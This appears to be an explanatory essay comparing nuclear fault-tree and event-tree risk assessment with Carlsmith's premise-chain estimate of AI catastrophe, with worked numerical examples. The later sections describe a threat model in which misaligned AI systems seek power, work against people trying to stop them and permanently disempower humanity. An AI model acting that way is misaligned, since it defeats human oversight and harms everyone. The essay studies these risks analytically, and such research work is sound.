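# Nuclear Fault Trees and Multi-Premise Estimates of AI Catastrophe

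## Two ways of calculating the chance of a catastrophe

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complicated system will fail badly and how much harm will follow. An analyst lists the ways an accident could unfold, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and combines the results. Engineers use PRA in the nuclear, aerospace and chemical industries, where the worst accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. Some researchers have used a similar-looking method to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. They split the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities.

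The nuclear calculation took its modern form in the 1970s. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people for three years in a study that the US Atomic Energy Commission began and its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), completed. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, covers water-cooled commercial reactors. The team had to estimate the risk because reactors of this type had run for only some 200 reactor-years in all, and none had melted its fuel. The team used event trees, which branch forward from a disturbance, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes, and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

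*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the AI calculation with the clearest structure. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems will escape human control, seek power and permanently disempower humanity. His argument is a premise chain with six steps. He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true, and multiplied them to get about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable and subjective, and offered them mainly so that people could see where they disagreed with him.

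Both calculations estimate the probability of an event that nobody has seen. The NRC analysts explained the method with coins and cards. Nobody has seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but the chance is 0.5 to the fiftieth power, or about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Four of a kind turns up in about one poker hand in 4,000, so two such hands in a row should turn up about once in 16 million tries. The method treats a rare event as a combination of more common events whose frequencies are known from counts. Carlsmith's steps are also more likely than the catastrophe they combine to produce, but nobody has counted how often they occur.

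### Conditional probability

Coins are a friendly example because one flip has no effect on the next. Pumps and premises are less obliging, and for them the multiplication needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, which mathematicians write P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. The chance that both happen is then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

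Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if the pumps share a power supply, and the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail together once in 200 attempts. That is fifty times as often, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

The same rule extends to any number of steps, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities this way. His fifth premise, for example, is that power-seeking by AI systems will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone. He estimates the chance of this in a world where such systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. That world is much stranger than the present one and harder to form opinions about.

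Forecasters also use conditional probabilities without linking them in a chain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of a deadly global AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and at 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid. An overall forecast would also require an estimate of how likely each kind of progress is.

### Frequency and degree of belief

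"One in 20,000 per reactor per year" and "5% by 2070" are different kinds of number. The first is a frequency, the average number of events for a given amount of operation. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have a core melt about once in 200 years, and the chance of at least one over five years would be about 2.5%. The NRC analysts advised against projecting much further than that, because they expected later reactors to be safer. A frequency also can't be used to predict when an event will happen. A "10,000-year flood" could come this century, and the label is accurate only if the climate and the landscape stay as they are.

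Carlsmith's 5% is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly he expects a catastrophe by 2070 given what he knows. It covers a period that will happen only once, so it isn't a rate that can be multiplied by an amount of exposure, such as years of reactor operation.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single number of this kind hides too much. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is one-third, but depending on the hidden faces, it could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. The roll itself is random, but this range comes from ignorance about the hidden faces, and Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in the case of AI. Someone with good evidence on both sides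 and someone with almost no evidence could each report a 25% chance of catastrophe, and a policymaker would want to know which kind of estimate it was.

The nuclear estimate also involves belief, so the contrast with reactors is less sharp than it may seem. Nobody in 1975 knew the true frequency of core melts. Two hundred reactor-years without one fit a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, but even at a rate of one in 200, the chance of such a record would be about 37%. Rasmussen's team allowed for its probabilities to be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction, and that margin describes the analysts' uncertainty about the frequency.

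### Three grounds for a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case against accepting estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept an estimate.

One way to calculate the chance of a catastrophe is induction from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Car insurers do this with past drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might shift their estimate by 20%, which they can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that no event has a single correct reference class and that the difference between cars and AI is one of degree, but they still think the difference is too large for the method to work for AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial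 revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI extinction. None of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model that both sides trust. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is an asteroid strike, which mixes deduction with induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much energy it would take to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The result is a defensible probability for a catastrophe that nobody has witnessed. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works "only because we're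 talking about a purely physical system". With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance.

That leaves subjective judgment, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. A good record doesn't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of everything, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for a standard scoring rule to show reliably which is better.

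Reactors do not fit this scheme well. The accidents that WASH-1400 covers were also unprecedented, and a reactor is not a purely physical system, because people run it. Rasmussen's team used data on operators' mistakes and maintenance errors as well as data on pumps and valves. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), lists human error among the major sources of risk that the team found. The team could not have made its estimate if the method worked only for purely physical systems.

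Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that although core melts had no reference class in 1975, stuck valves and operator errors did. The induction applies to the parts, and the engineering drawings show how the parts fit together. This answer preserves most of their argument, but they would have to drop the phrase "purely physical". The test would then be whether the parts have a track record and whether anyone knows how they combine.

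The NRC analysts could quantify human error, but they could not fully cover sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate how often people would attempt it. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. He writes that contamination from a melted reactor is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas the AI systems he worries about would be working against the people who wanted to stop them.

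Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they again find neither a useful reference class nor a precise model for AI risk. They now illustrate deduction with poker instead of asteroids, and their standard is a precise model rather than a purely physical system, which is fairer to reactors. They accept in principle that one-off events can be given probabilities, but they argue that these estimates of AI risk lack the justification that a government owes to people whose freedom it restricts.

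Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that policymakers can use such numbers anyway. She argues that words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk leaves open by how much. She also argues that it is useful to watch a forecast change. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24, fifteen days after Al Jazeera had published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, and success on a question that was settled within three months is a poor guide to how well people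 can forecast human extinction.

Her better argument concerns disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. We can infer what each person had expected from the size of the change, which is useful even if both estimates are bad.

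The first person's beliefs in the example contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk they started with. The rule for conditional probability reveals the contradiction but not which number should change. To decide that, they would need to learn more about cyberattacks or AI.

### Model-based and judgment-based estimates

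Nuclear engineers also often guessed at the chance of a major accident before 1975. Wellock recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and arrived at around one in a million per reactor-year. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with very little operating data could conclude only that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another attempt, which mixed judgment with failure data, gave figures between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup>. In May 1973, Rasmussen told the commission that a core melt with serious health consequences was a one-in-a-million event. He had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock calls the figure "more judgment than method". Fifteen months later, his team's draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000. The two figures are for slightly different accidents, but by Wellock's account the result surprised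 even Rasmussen.

In a model-based estimate, data or tested theory largely determine the structure and the inputs, so another analyst who followed the same rules would get a similar number. In a judgment-based estimate, the structure or the inputs mainly express what a person or a panel believes. If a result can surprise the person who calculates it, at least some of its content comes from something other than that person's beliefs. The two kinds of estimate are ends of a scale, with the asteroid estimate near the model-based end and a bare guess about extinction near the other. WASH-1400 falls in between, since its analysts had to decide which accidents to include and what to do where they had little data. Carlsmith's estimate is easier to inspect than a bare guess because he shows his steps, but he chose the steps and supplied the numbers himself.

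Four features mostly determine which kind of calculation an estimate is. The most obvious is whether its input probabilities come from records of actual failures or from someone's opinion. The system boundary matters as much, because analysts can only add up the accidents they have listed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take WASH-1400 as an inspiration for their field but see a serious obstacle in setting that boundary. They argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but that nobody can yet do so for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended settings.

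Both methods have to account for dependencies, such as two pumps that share one power supply. These can occur among the thousands of components in a fault tree or the handful of premises in an AI estimate. The methods differ in how far they can be checked against experience. Every year that a reactor runs, with or without an accident, adds a little evidence about how often cores melt, while a forecast of catastrophe by 2070 can be checked against only one outcome.

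## How event trees and fault trees yield a reactor accident frequency

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Most of the systems that carry this heat away need alternating current, which normally comes from the grid. The NRC expects emergency diesel generators to supply it if the grid fails. If the generators fail too, the plant has a station blackout. Batteries can then run some instruments and valves for a limited time, but the core eventually overheats unless someone restores power.

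A small model of this accident, with illustrative numbers, is enough to show every step of a nuclear PRA. The plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, about once every 33 years. It has three diesel generators, any one of which can supply enough power. Each generator has a 0.05 probability of failing when the plant needs it. This is the sum of a 0.005 chance that it does not start, a 0.03 chance that it starts but later stops running, and a 0.015 chance that it is out for maintenance. If all three fail, the probability that nobody restores power in time is 0.1.

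### Initiating events and event trees

The analyst begins by listing initiating events. Smith (2022), in *U.S. Nuclear Industry Processes for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, divides them into internal and external events. Internal events are either loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks or a valve opens and water escapes from the cooling circuit, or transients, which force the reactor to shut down without a leak. Earthquakes, fires and floods are external events, which analysts treat separately because they need special techniques.

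One disturbance sometimes needs several entries on the list. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), the technical manual for the NRC's PRA software, splits the loss of grid power into four classes by cause: the plant, its switchyard, the wider grid or the weather. Each class has its own frequency and pattern of repair times, so an average over all four would hide the long outages that matter most.

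For each initiating event, the analyst draws an event tree. The tree for the example has two branch points. If at least one generator supplies power, the cooling systems work and the core survives. If none does, the outcome depends on whether someone restores power in time. Only one of the three resulting sequences ends in core damage.

Real trees are larger. A sample tree in the SAPHIRE manual also starts with the loss of grid power, but it has branch points for seven systems and 12 sequences, six of which end in core damage. In one of these, the reactor shuts down as it should and two cooling systems work, but the auxiliary feedwater system, the high-pressure injection system and the pressure relief valves all fail. In its work on station blackouts, the NRC also considered systems that can remove heat without alternating current. The example has no separate branch for these systems, which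 affect it only by giving the operators more time to restore power.

To find the frequency of a sequence, Smith and colleagues multiply two quantities:

frequency of sequence = f × S.

Here f is the frequency of the initiating event, in events per year, and S is the probability that the rest of the sequence follows. The frequency can be greater than one, since a plant may have several minor disturbances a year, but S can't. Each probability that goes into S is conditional on everything earlier in the sequence, as in Carlsmith's premise chain.

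### Fault trees and their gates

The event tree shows that the generators matter but doesn't give the probability that all three fail. To calculate it, the analyst draws a fault tree whose top event is "no generator supplies power". The top event is the output of an AND gate, since all three generators have to fail. The AND gate's inputs are three OR gates, one for each generator, since a generator is lost if it doesn't start, stops running or is out for maintenance. The tree has nine basic events.

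An AND gate uses the multiplication rule. For independent events, it reduces to

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The formula for an OR gate is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction is there because adding the two probabilities counts the cases in which both events happen twice. When the events are rare, these cases are so few that analysts usually ignore them and simply add. This is the rare-event approximation:

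P(A or B or C …) ≈ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + …

According to the NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely and colleagues, 1981), adding the probabilities gives a result within about 10% of the true value if each is below 0.1, and any error makes failure look more likely than it is. The 10% figure holds only for a handful of events, because the sum must also be small. For ten independent events with a probability of 0.09 each, the sum is 0.9, but the chance that at least one happens is 0.61.

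For one generator, the sum is 0.005 + 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.05. The exact formula for independent events gives 0.0493. The sum is arguably the better answer here because the three failures exclude one another, so nothing is counted twice. For example, a generator that is disassembled in the workshop can't also fail to start.

The AND gate then gives 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, or one chance in 8,000 that all three generators fail when the grid does. The core damage frequency from this sequence is

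0.03 × 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> × 0.1 ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per reactor-year,

or about once in 2.7 million reactor-years. The calculation treats the generators as independent, and a shared weakness like the two pumps' common power supply would raise the figure.

### Minimal cut sets

Working through the tree gate by gate gives the right answer here only because no basic event appears in it twice. In a real plant, one power supply or water pipe may serve many machines, so its failure can appear in several places in the tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey *Fault Tree Analysis* uses the example of a computer with two processors and one power supply. In a simplified version, the computer fails if both processors stop, and each processor stops if it breaks or loses power. Suppose each processor breaks with probability 0.01 and the power supply fails with probability 0.001. An analyst going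 gate by gate would give each processor a failure probability of about 0.011 and multiply the two to get about 0.00012. But the power supply can stop both processors by itself, so the true figure is about 0.0011, nine times as high.

Analysts avoid this mistake by doing the logic before the arithmetic. If C1 and C2 stand for the broken processors and PS for the broken power supply, the computer fails when

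(C1 or PS) and (C2 or PS)

is true. Written out in full, that is

(C1 and C2) or (C1 and PS) or (PS and C2) or PS.

PS alone is enough to cause the failure, so the analyst drops the two redundant combinations that pair it with a processor. The remaining combinations, {PS} and {C1, C2}, are the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set with one member, such as {PS}, marks a weak point in the design that the analyst can see before putting in any numbers.

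Each minimal cut set for the generators contains one failure from each generator. There are three ways to lose each generator, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cut sets. The table groups them by type.

| What happens to the three generators | Number of cut sets | Probability of each (millionths) | Total (millionths) | Do operating rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three stop running | 1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |
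| Two stop running, one in maintenance | 3 | 13.5 | 40.5 | Yes |
| Two stop running, one does not start | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | Yes |
| One stops running, one in maintenance, one does not start | 6 | 2.25 | 13.5 | Yes |
| One stops running, two do not start | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | Yes |
| One in maintenance, two do not start | 3 | 0.375 | 1.125 | Yes |
| None of the three starts | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Yes |
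| One stops running, two in maintenance | 3 | 6.75 | 20.25 | No |
| One does not start, two in maintenance | 3 | 1.125 | 3.375 | No |
| All three in maintenance | 1 | 3.375 | 3.375 | No |
| **All cut sets** | **27** | | **125** | |

The total of 125 millionths is the same 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> as before. But seven of the cut sets have two or more generators in maintenance at once, which a plant's operating rules forbid. Multiplying 0.015 by 0.015 gives such an overlap a small probability because it treats the maintenance outages as independent. They are not independent, because staff check what is already out of service before they start maintenance on anything else.

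Analysts therefore delete the forbidden combinations. Idaho National Laboratory's training manual *SAPHIRE 8 Advanced* includes a sample rule that removes every cut set with two diesel generators in maintenance. In the example, this leaves 20 cut sets with a total of 98 millionths and lowers the core damage frequency by 22%, to about 2.9 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. The deletion assumes that staff obey the rule against having two generators in maintenance at once. Assuming independence can thus make an accident look too likely as well as too unlikely.

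A model of a whole plant can produce millions of minimal cut sets, so the software discards any whose probability is below a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a million, the example would lose the seven cut sets in which at least two generators fail to start. Together they make up less than 3% of the original total. Analysts can check whether a cutoff is too high by lowering it and seeing if the total changes.

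Adding up the cut sets is another use of the rare-event approximation. By default, SAPHIRE uses a slightly different formula, the minimal cut set upper bound, which can't exceed one. If the cut sets have probabilities C1, C2 and so on, the bound is

1 − (1 − C1) × (1 − C2) × …

Smith and colleagues compare the methods on two cut sets that share a basic event and have probabilities of 0.07 and 0.04. Simple addition gives 0.11 and the upper bound gives 0.107. Addition double-counts the 0.014 probability that both cut sets occur, so the exact answer is 0.096. When the probabilities are in the millionths, as in the generator example, the three methods agree to several digits, so the choice of formula is unlikely to cause a significant error in a nuclear PRA.

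### Probabilities, sums and uncertainty

Operating records supply most of the raw numbers for the basic events, but a record of failures per hour isn't yet a probability. If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails at some point during t hours is

1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>.

A generator that fails at a rate of about 0.0013 per hour and has to run for 24 hours has a 0.03 probability of failing, as in the example. The maintenance figure of 0.015 is the fraction of time the generator is out of service, which is about five and a half days a year.

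The chance that nobody restores power combines physics with data. Calculations of heat and battery life give the time available, which ends when the batteries run down or the water no longer covers the core. The probability is then the share of grid outages that last longer than that. Smith and colleagues fit a curve to the recorded outages, so that the chance of an outage longer than t hours is

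e<sup>−(t/β)<sup>α</sup></sup>,

where α sets the shape of the curve and β its time scale. In the example, one outage in ten is too long.

Event trees and fault trees are poor at representing time, and this can matter more than the choice of formula. If one generator does not start and another runs for ten hours before it stops, the operators have had ten hours to repair the grid connection, but a simple model assumes both generators failed at the start. In a demonstration case of this kind from Idaho National Laboratory, with one hour allowed for recovering power, the simple calculation gives the cut set a frequency of 1.09 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per year. Correcting for when the running generator fails lowers the frequency to 1.53 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per year, about a seventh as much.

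Once every sequence has a frequency, the analyst adds up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. The total includes the example's 3.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> and the contributions from pipe breaks, fires and every other initiating event on the list. The frequencies can be added because a single accident follows only one path through a tree.

The failures in a sequence must also be consistent with the systems that work in it. In the sample tree's sequence where the injection system fails, the component cooling water system, which cools other equipment, still works. A combination of failures that disabled the injection system by cutting off this cooling water would contradict the sequence. Before adding anything up, SAPHIRE removes such combinations by comparing the cut sets of the failed systems with those of the systems assumed to work.

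So far, each input has been a single number, but nobody knows a generator's failure probability exactly. Analysts give each input a range of possible values, with some more likely than others. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the total and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, and analysts usually report the mean and low and high percentiles.

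If the three generators are the same model, an error in the analyst's estimate for one probably applies to all three, so SAPHIRE draws one failure probability for the whole group. Suppose that this probability is equally likely to be 0.025 or 0.075, which still averages 0.05. The core damage frequency is then either 4.7 × 10<sup>-8</sup> or 1.3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. The calculation cubes the failure probability, so a threefold range in the input becomes a 27-fold range in the result. The mean also rises to 6.6 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, which is 75% more than the analyst would get by using 0.05 throughout. The generators still fail independently of one another at whichever probability is drawn.

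### From core damage to consequences

A damaged core doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, an introduction for the public, divides the full analysis into three levels.

Level 1 ends with the core damage frequency. Level 2 starts from the sequences that damage the core and estimates how often the plant releases radioactive material. The analyst estimates how well the containment (the building and systems around the reactor) would withstand the accident. This depends on factors such as whether tubes in the steam generators rupture and whether water can still cool the core debris. In the software, the frequency of a group of core damage sequences becomes the initiating-event frequency for a Level 2 event tree. If the containment failed in one out of ten blackouts that damaged the core (another illustrative number), the example would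 give a release about 3.8 × 10<sup>-8</sup> times a year.

Level 3 estimates the harm from each release, including injuries, cancers and contaminated land. The results depend on wind, rain, how many people live nearby and how quickly they evacuate. As an example of a Level 3 result, the NRC gives a one-in-a-million chance that an accident exposes a person living near the plant to as much radiation as a chest X-ray.

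Errors at each level carry over to the next, which adds its own. Level 1 mostly concerns machines that people have operated, tested and repaired for decades, whereas Level 2 concerns the behaviour of melted fuel. The case for calling a nuclear PRA a model-based estimate is therefore strongest for the core damage frequency.

### What fixes the shape of the tree

A different tree would give a different answer, but plant drawings and operating procedures limit the analyst's choices in drawing it. The drawings show which parts connect to which. If water has to pass through a pump and then a valve, the failure of either one stops the flow, so the two failures go under an OR gate. If two pumps can each do the whole job, their failures go under an AND gate. The procedures determine what the staff will do after a failure, and therefore which human errors belong in the tree. They also determine which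 combinations the analyst should delete, such as two generators being in maintenance at the same time.

Analysts need success criteria, such as "one generator out of three", because drawings and procedures don't show how much equipment is enough. They get these criteria from simulations of how heat and fluids move through the reactor. According to What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, analysts run such simulations, along with reactor physics calculations, on each scenario with a significant frequency to find out whether it damages the core.

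Success criteria can matter more than any input probability. Suppose the simulations showed that the plant in the example needed two generators rather than one. The system would then fail if any two were lost. If p is the failure probability of one generator, the probability of this is

3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) + p<sup>3</sup>.

With p = 0.05 this comes to 0.00725, which is 58 times the earlier figure. The core damage frequency rises to about 2.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, even though the generators are as reliable as before. Under the old criterion, each generator would have to fail almost four times as often to produce the same increase.

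Translating drawings into gates is regular enough that engineers are trying to automate it. Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, use language models to extract a plant's functions, systems, components and ways of failing from written descriptions. A human analyst reviews the result, and fixed rules then turn it into a fault tree. To test such a tree against one drawn by experts, they compare minimal cut sets instead of diagrams, because two trees can look different and still describe the same failures. By this test, two analysts have built the same model if their cut sets match.

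In practice, the NRC's models don't exactly match the plants' own. Smith reports that the NRC's have about 1,000 basic events each, while the plants' have about 2,000. Analysts have to judge how finely to divide a pump into parts and whether to include a minor valve, because the drawings don't specify this. But the NRC has compared its models with the plants' PRAs at the level of individual cut sets, so when the two differ, engineers can find the combination of failures responsible and check it against the drawings.

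### Ranking the parts

Analysts can use the cut sets to work out what a plant's owner should fix, which a core damage frequency of 3.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> doesn't show by itself. They change one basic event and recalculate the total. Smith and colleagues define several measures of importance, and analysts often use three of them together. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing a given basic event. The risk reduction ratio is the factor by which the total would fall if the event never happened, and the risk increase ratio is the factor by which it would rise if the event always happened. The table gives all three for one of the generators and for the failure to restore power, using all 27 cut sets.

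| Basic event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk reduction ratio | Risk increase ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator stops running | 0.03 | 60% | 2.5 | 20 |
| Generator is in maintenance | 0.015 | 30% | 1.4 | 20 |
| Generator does not start | 0.005 | 10% | 1.1 | 20 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.1 | 100% | Unlimited | 10 |

An owner who can afford only one improvement to the generators should make them less likely to stop once they have started. Preventing failures to keep running in one generator would cut the frequency of this accident by a factor of 2.5, and preventing them in all three would cut it by a factor of about 16. Failures to start contribute much less, but their risk increase ratio is just as high, because a generator supplies no power whichever way it fails. Making the starting equipment more reliable would lower the accident frequency only slightly,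 but the plant still has to keep testing it so that it doesn't become less reliable.

Impossible cut sets distort the ranking as well as the total, so an owner who left them in would overestimate the importance of the maintenance schedule. When the analyst deletes the seven forbidden cut sets, maintenance's share of the total falls from 30% to 19%, and the share from running failures rises to 70%.

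An error can make the total wrong without changing the rankings. If the grid failed three times as often as the analyst thought, the core damage frequency in the example would triple, but every figure in the table would stay the same. In a full PRA, though, the same error would understate the importance of everything connected with blackouts relative to everything connected with pipe breaks. The rankings also omit any part that the analyst left out of the tree.

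The NRC also uses its models to judge how serious a particular fault was. Suppose an inspector finds that one of the three generators had been broken for 30 days without anyone noticing. During that time, the plant depended on two generators, and its core damage frequency from blackouts was 7.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per year instead of 3.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. Over the 30 days, this raised the probability of core damage by about 5.9 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, which is as much blackout risk as the plant would normally accumulate in a year and a half.

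## How a chain of premises yields a probability of AI catastrophe

Carlsmith's calculation simply multiplies six probabilities, so most of the effort goes into defining what they are probabilities of. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems are advanced, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans based on a model of the world and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people.

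For his purposes, an APS system is misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways because of a problem with its objectives. He counts only what the system would do in situations it actually meets. The six premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it. With his 2021 probabilities, they are:

1. Feasibility: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
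2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build aligned APS systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Damage: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
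6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment will drastically reduce the value of the futures that humanity could realistically have had (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith calls this a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind.

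In a note of May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed. Small changes would have been enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) doubles the product. He later cut the report to less than half its length for a chapter in the Oxford University Press book *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In the chapter's conclusion, he again puts the risk at "greater than 10%", but over his lifetime rather than by 2070.

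### The chain as an event tree

The premises can be drawn as an event tree with six branch points. At each one, events either continue towards catastrophe or leave that path.

| Branch point | Probability of continuing | Chance of getting past this point | Chance of leaving here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
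| Damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Two exits from the chain account for about two-thirds of the probability. In one, nobody can build APS systems by 2070. In the other, building aligned systems turns out not to be much harder than building misaligned ones. The last exit accounts for almost none of the probability, partly because the earlier premises are unlikely to all hold.

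In the SAPHIRE manual's sample tree, half of the sequences end in core damage. Carlsmith's tree has seven end points, and multiplying the probabilities of its premises counts only one of them as a catastrophe and treats the other six as carrying no risk.

Carlsmith points out that this kind of catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. Someone might build a misaligned APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A developer might deploy one by accident, even though it didn't look attractive to deploy. A system that lacks one of the three defining properties might still seek power. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the chance of this kind of catastrophe. There is a 94.9% chance that at least one premise is false. If the chance of catastrophe in those cases averaged 2%, they would add 1.9 percentage points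 and bring the total to about 7%. Carlsmith says he would add a point or two for such cases, though he calls the adjustment unprincipled.

Most of that addition would have to come from the exits for incentives and alignment difficulty. Carlsmith thinks almost any story of this kind of catastrophe requires something like APS systems and involves enormous damage and the loss of human control, so one is unlikely after an exit at those branch points. He thinks the chain is more likely to omit cases where incentives are weak, or where alignment is fairly easy and people fail at it anyway. The exits for incentives and alignment difficulty have a combined probability of 44%, so the average chance of catastrophe after them would have to be between 2% and 5% to add one or two percentage points. It would have to be about 12% to add as much risk as the chain itself contains, and Carlsmith doubts that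 the missing scenarios account for anything close to half of the risk.

Carlsmith's tree also excludes AI catastrophes in which people misuse systems that do what they are told, those that misaligned systems cause without seeking power, and any that occur after 2070.

### What lies under the branches

In the blackout example, the probability of losing all the generators came from a fault tree. Carlsmith doesn't use fault trees for his branches. He gives several paragraphs of reasons for each premise and then assigns it a probability.

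Some of these reasons have the form of a fault tree. Carlsmith expects APS systems to be worth building mainly because planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks. He also thinks the available training methods might push developers towards such systems, or these properties might emerge by themselves as systems become more sophisticated. Any one of the three would be enough for people to build APS systems, so an engineer would put them under an OR gate. If each had an independent 40% chance, the gate would give 78%, close to his 80%. But Carlsmith doesn't assign probabilities to the separate reasons, so nobody can check whether his 80% follows from them.

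The chain amounts to a single minimal cut set with six members, which makes the nuclear measures of importance nearly useless. Every premise has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%, because the only cut set contains all of them. Every risk reduction ratio is unlimited, because the product falls to zero if any premise is false. Halving the probability of any premise halves the total, so the calculation gives no reason to work on alignment rather than on incentives. That decision would depend on which is easier to change, and the chain doesn't include that information.

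The steps are also propositions rather than components. A mechanic can establish whether a generator started, and "did not start" means much the same at another plant. But two people could agree on every fact about AI in 2070 and still disagree about whether alignment had been "much harder" or the incentives "strong". Carlsmith concedes that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. The damage premise is the most concrete because its threshold is in dollars. He compares the threshold with the costs of Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion) and the Chernobyl accident (about $770 billion).

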